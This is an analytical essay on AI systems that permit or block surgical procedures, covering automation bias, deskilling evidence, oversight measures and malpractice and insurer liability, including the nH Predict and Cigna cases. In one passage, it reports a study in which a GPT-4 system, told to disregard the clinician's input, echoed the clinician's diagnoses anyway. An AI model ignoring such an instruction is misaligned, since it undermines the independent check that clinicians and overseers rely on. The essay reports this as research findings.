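The design of the software can narrow this gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compares its own diagnoses with the clinician's and comments on where they differ (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). In a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. Those who gave their own view first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the AI's. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups.

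For several diagnostic tasks, clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians alone, but the studies vary widely and carry a substantial risk of bias, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Combinations that outperform both the clinician and the AI are harder to find. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier project on breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its developers trained the model to do best on the slides that pathologists find hardest, and to pass other slides to a person. That seems more promising than having a clinician check everything the AI does.

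Always obeying a gate helps only when the system is right more often than the surgeon in the cases where they disagree. Most of the blocks in the earlier example were wrong, so surgeons who accepted them all would have done more harm than good unless a wrong procedure was much worse than a wrong refusal. Real records also often lack facts needed for the answer, unlike exam-style cases.

### Loss of skill

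A surgeon who has relied for years on an AI system to permit or block procedures may be worse at judging patients without it. The evidence on this loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

In a 2025 Polish study, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network). The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and he suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

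The study was observational, so other changes over the same months could explain some of the fall. The researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, but nobody randomly chose which examinations took place without AI. Doctors may, for instance, have switched it off for patients they expected to be straightforward.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from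 their starting rate.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is removed. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, a habit that could carry over into unaided examinations on the same day.

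However, the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some damage. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Spotting a polyp is also a different skill from deciding whether someone needs an operation, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI weakens surgeons' ability to make that decision. If it does, the loss would show during an outage, when surgeons have to make every decision without the system.

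### Why a gate may be harder to check than advice

In most of these experiments, clinicians saw an AI suggestion while answering an open question. A system that permits or blocks procedures instead responds to a surgeon who has already decided to operate. Nobody has tested clinicians with such a system, so its effect on their attention can only be inferred.

When the system permits a procedure the surgeon already plans to perform, there is no disagreement that might prompt a second look. The closest evidence comes from mammography. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers normally detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when AI wrongly marked the images as clear. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

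AI can also make clinicians more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when radiology residents changed only their confidence in a reading, they usually did so because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. A system that permits a procedure could reassure a surgeon in the same way.

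False permits are probably even harder to catch because they are rare. With the error rates in the earlier example, a surgeon who planned 500 procedures a year would receive about 34 blocks, of which 25 would be wrong, and about 466 permits, of which one would be wrong. The surgeon would learn to distrust blocks and trust permits. That is sensible on average, but it would leave the surgeon least alert to the error that lets an unsuitable patient have laser surgery.

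Wrong blocks are easier to notice, but contesting them takes effort. A surgeon might contest a block for a patient in severe pain but accept one in a borderline case, especially at the end of a long clinic. Patients who lose treatment this way would be hard to find afterwards, because an uncontested block looks the same as one the surgeon agreed with.

### Measures that might help

**Recording the clinician's view first** gives the surgeon a chance to think before seeing the system's verdict, but there is little evidence that it prevents automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who answered first with clinicians who saw the AI's answer first. Those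 who saw the AI first did slightly better overall, but the difference was not significant. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how well clinicians resist bad advice.

The stronger reason for recording the clinician's first view is that it makes oversight measurable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining the changes that made things worse as well as those that helped. With a system that permits or blocks surgery, nearly every surgeon's initial decision would be "operate", so recording it would reveal nothing. Surgeons should instead enter the facts that could count against treatment, such as where the reflux is and whether the patient may need the vein for a bypass.

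The gate should not receive that entry before it reaches a verdict. Although instructed to disregard the clinician's input, Everett and colleagues' AI listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases after reading the clinician's answers, compared with 3% when it answered first. A gate will often have the same problem, since the record usually includes the surgeon's argument for operating.

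**Flagging doubtful verdicts** has support from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

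The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also helps only if the other models detect the error. All six models in the South Korean test of cancer drug rules tended to treat missing facts as favourable, so a panel of such models might show green for a procedure that the system wrongly permitted.

**Inserting test cases** would let a hospital measure how often surgeons catch false permits without waiting for real ones, which are rare. The hospital could add fictitious unsuitable patients, each with a permit, to the list that surgeons review before the day of treatment. The experiments with planted errors show that this method can measure whether clinicians notice mistakes, but they don't show that regular testing keeps clinicians alert. If surgeons caught 15 of 30 such patients, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 31%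 and 69%. The method also misses anything a surgeon would notice only with a real patient in the room.

**Auditing permits as well as blocks** depends least on the surgeon's attention. Reviewers should judge each case before they see the system's decision, because they are also prone to automation bias. Reviewing the 10% sample of permits described earlier would take about 156 hours at ten minutes a case and would find roughly two mistakes. Reviewers would probably find more if they added permits where the surgeon had recorded a concern or the record lacked a required fact. They would still need the random sample, because only that sample can be used to estimate how often the gate wrongly permits a procedure.

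## Who is liable when the gate is wrong?

If a gate's mistake injures a patient, the surgeon will probably face a claim, because courts in malpractice cases compare the surgeon's conduct with what a careful clinician would have done. The case against the hospital and the manufacturer is stronger when the surgeon had less freedom to disagree with the gate. No such gate is known to exist, so this section relies on general legal rules, experiments with mock jurors, and lawsuits against insurers that use software to screen claims. The rules are American unless stated otherwise.

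### What the patient has to prove

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, set out the basic test in the United States and Germany. The patient must show that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. Courts traditionally judged a breach by the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

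A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as installing a gate without testing it. A patient who sues the manufacturer generally has to prove that the product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. A payer's liability depends mainly on its contract with the patient and on insurance law.

The table lists the main argument a patient could make against each party. The patient would also have to prove that the failure caused the injury.

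| | Clinician | Hospital | Manufacturer | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon follows a wrong permit | A careful surgeon would have noticed the error | It kept using a gate it should have known was faulty | A defect produced the permit | Usually none, since it only agreed to pay |
| Surgeon overrides a correct block | A careful surgeon would have stopped | It let overrides become routine | Constant false blocks had taught staff to ignore the gate | Usually none |
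| A wrong block delays care | A careful surgeon would have challenged it | Its override process was too slow | The design had no safe way to release the laser | It broke its promises about how it decides claims |
| The system is down | The surgeon mishandled the manual procedure | It had no adequate fallback | A preventable fault caused the outage | Usually none, unless its own system delayed approval |

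### When the surgeon follows a permit

Suppose the gate clears a patient for ablation of a healthy vein, and five years later she needs that vein for a leg bypass. If she sues, the surgeon can point to the permit, but her expert can reply that the ultrasound report showed reflux only at the groin and that a careful surgeon would have read it. Causation is harder to prove, because she has to show that losing the vein left her with a worse result. She may also have run out of time to sue.

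The manufacturer would probably rely on the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device must warn the physician about its risks, and the physician decides what those risks mean for each patient. A company that told surgeons its software does not account for the location of the reflux would have a good defence against a claim that it failed to warn.

The doctrine assumes that the physician makes the decision. This still holds when the system permits a procedure, since the surgeon can decline to operate. It holds much less well when the system blocks a procedure and the surgeon cannot override it. Warning the surgeon about false blocks is then useless, because the surgeon cannot act on the warning. A court might instead require the company to warn patients directly, or focus on whether the design was safe.

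Federal law can also prevent, or pre-empt, a claim under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that it pre-empts most claims about the safety of a device that has gone through the FDA's premarket approval. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements. The 510(k) route gives manufacturers much less protection, and the position for De Novo devices is less settled. A gate risky enough to need premarket approval could therefore be the hardest to sue over, and an injured patient might have to rely on claims against the surgeon and the hospital.

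### When the surgeon overrides a block

Suppose the gate blocks fully ablative laser treatment because the patient is taking isotretinoin. The surgeon overrides the block, and the patient develops permanent scars. Her lawyer has a record of the block and the name of the surgeon who overrode it.

Tobia and colleagues tested how jurors might react to a physician who rejects a computer's advice. In March 2020 they asked American adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score suggests less risk of liability.

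Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| Physician's decision | US adults (2021 study) | US adults (2026 study) | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
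| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejects unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups rated physicians higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, the American adults in the first study slightly preferred physicians who accepted it, but the later groups showed no significant difference.

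These results suggest that the surgeon's risk depends on what the gate has blocked. A surgeon who overrides a block to give an unusual treatment resembles the physician in the second row, who got the lowest ratings in every group. The surgeon who used the ablative laser is probably in that position. But if a gate required three months of compression stockings and the surgeon overrode it to follow the specialist guidelines, the closest match is the last row, and the surgeon seems to face little extra risk for the override.

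The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in the first American sample to 0.7 in the second. Americans may have become less deferential to medical AI, but the second study also asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit and worded the question differently.

Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, without hearing competing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Both studies used the same cancer scenario. The first study excluded about a third of the people who completed it, mostly for failing comprehension checks, although the results held with them included. The German physicians all came from academic hospitals and may judge differently from the specialists courts appoint. In both studies the AI only gave advice, so jurors might be harsher on a surgeon who had to unlock a laser to proceed.

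An override can also lead to criminal charges, as it did for the Vanderbilt nurse, though she had taken the wrong drug and was not disputing a medical judgement.

### When a block delays treatment

A patient with a torn retina might lose her sight because a gate blocked the laser. If the surgeon could have used emergency access but did not try, the patient has a plausible malpractice claim against the surgeon. If the gate had no override, the surgeon has a good defence, and the patient would do better to argue that the manufacturer designed an unsafe gate and the hospital should not have installed it.

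She would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved her sight. Suppose prompt treatment would have saved the sight of 40 of every 100 patients who went blind after a similar delay. Under the traditional rule she would lose, because the chance that the delay caused her blindness is below 50%. For the same reason, none of the 100 could prove that the delay blinded them, even though it blinded 40. Some states instead compensate patients for the lost chance of a better result.

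### The UnitedHealth case

The American litigation over automated refusals that has progressed furthest concerns insurance. In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth, whose Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative to traditional Medicare. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

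The dispute is about nH Predict, software that compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after a serious illness or injury. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its estimates. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that medical directors make the decisions.

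The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is an allegation, based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 requests, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. It would still be worrying if many patients with good cases never appealed.

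The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) decided which legal claims could continue. Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued new refusals after successful appeals and paid the few insurance claims that reached the late stages, which would make the process almost impossible to finish. At this stage of the case, he had to assume that the allegations were true.

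Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law already governs how these plans decide what to cover. This rule is separate from the one that protects approved medical devices. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions, so a court can examine whether the company did what it promised without judging Medicare's standards.

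The surviving claims therefore do not depend on whether nH Predict was accurate. UnitedHealth could lose even if every refusal was medically correct, and it could win despite many wrong refusals if its doctors really made them. Telling patients in the documents that software might make these decisions would have made the plaintiffs' case much weaker without improving their care.

In August 2026 the company asked to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator (UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026)). The doctrine is relevant because one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the amount that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). The court allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their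 experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). On 4 September UnitedHealth denied all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. It also has not found that nH Predict made coverage decisions or was inaccurate.

### The Cigna case

A similar case against Cigna depends partly on a promise of human review. The plaintiffs say that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject insurance claims in batches without opening patients' files. Their complaint relies on a ProPublica report of more than 300,000 refusals over two months (Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*). In March 2025 a judge in California let some of the plaintiffs' legal claims proceed because Cigna's rules required a doctor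 to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)).

In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and notes that the court dismissed one claim for every plaintiff and two others for three plaintiffs. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still gathering evidence (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces its own lawsuit.

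### When the system is down

If an outage leads to a patient's injury, her best claim is probably against the hospital. Outages are common enough that the hospital could hardly call one unforeseeable. She would still have to prove that a reasonable fallback would have prevented her injury. If the surgeon treated her without the gate, the surgeon's liability would depend on whether a careful surgeon would have gone ahead with the information available that day. A claim against the software company would need evidence that a defect in its software or the company's carelessness caused the outage.

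Cyberattacks complicate a patient's claim because the attacker may never be identified. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) concludes that Danish law would efficiently compensate a patient injured in an attack on a surgical robot, because compensation depends on the harm and little on whether an attack or an ordinary malfunction caused it. The patient can also use a public compensation scheme instead of suing the manufacturer. An American patient would usually have to identify someone at fault, such as a hospital that had ignored a security warning.

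### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient would have to prove that the gate was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

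The directive does not cover negligence by a surgeon or hospital. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Negligence claims therefore remain under each country's own law. In many countries, a patient may find it easier to sue the gate's manufacturer than a hospital that ignored the gate's warnings.

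### Logs and contracts

All these claims depend on records of what the gate did and who knew about it. Bloomberg Government reports that some insurers deny using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, which patients can find hard to disprove.

In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI board supervised it. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations of the staff who recommended care, and documents on the savings it expected from buying the software's developer. Some of the records go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed.

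But UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the court considered them irrelevant to a claim that the company broke a promise about who decides. A patient who claimed that a gate was defectively designed would have a much better argument for seeing them. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) advises policyholders' lawyers to request records of AI use in every coverage dispute.

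A gate's log should record the version of the rules, the facts the gate used, the time of each decision, who saw it, and any reason for an override. After a delayed retina operation, the log could show whether the surgeon learned of the block at 9 pm or only at midnight. It could also be evidence against the hospital, for example if it showed that surgeons had overridden the same faulty rule 50 times before anyone investigated it.

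Contracts between the hospital and the supplier often decide who finally pays. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay $2 million for an injury caused by the software, but the contract limits the supplier's liability to $200,000. The hospital or its insurer would cover the other $1.8 million. Before signing, a hospital should make sure that the supplier will keep old versions of the model and release the logs after an injury. Without them, neither the patient nor the hospital may be able to prove that the software was at fault.

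What a hospital tells patients could also affect its liability. If a consent form says that the surgeon decides on treatment, but a gate can block the treatment, a patient might argue that the hospital misled her. UnitedHealth's members make a similar argument against the insurer.

### Does liability push surgeons to obey?

Liability probably encourages physicians to follow the gate when it recommends standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians who want to avoid liability have a strong incentive to follow such advice. The incentive holds even when the advice is wrong, since participants in their study gave the highest ratings to physicians who had accepted standard advice that harmed the patient.

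Tobia and colleagues point out that the chance of losing a lawsuit also depends on the chance of injuring the patient. Suppose a surgeon is sure that a block is wrong. Accepting it carries a 10% risk of serious harm, and overriding it carries a 2% risk. Suppose also that jurors would blame the surgeon for 30% of injuries after an accepted block and 60% after an override. The risk of liability is then 3% for accepting the block (10% × 30%) and 1.2% for overriding it (2% × 60%), so overriding is safer for both the surgeon and the patient.

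Surgeons may see overriding a block as riskier for themselves than accepting it. An override leaves a record with the surgeon's name on it, whereas a patient who deteriorates after an accepted block may never learn that the gate was involved. Surgeons who obeyed every block to protect themselves would leave many suitable patients untreated.

Pressure from employers may matter more than fear of a lawsuit. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, reports that the developer of nH Predict set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A hospital that wants surgeons to use their judgement could require anyone who accepts a block to record why and what will happen to the patient next, so that accepting a block leaves as clear a record as overriding one.
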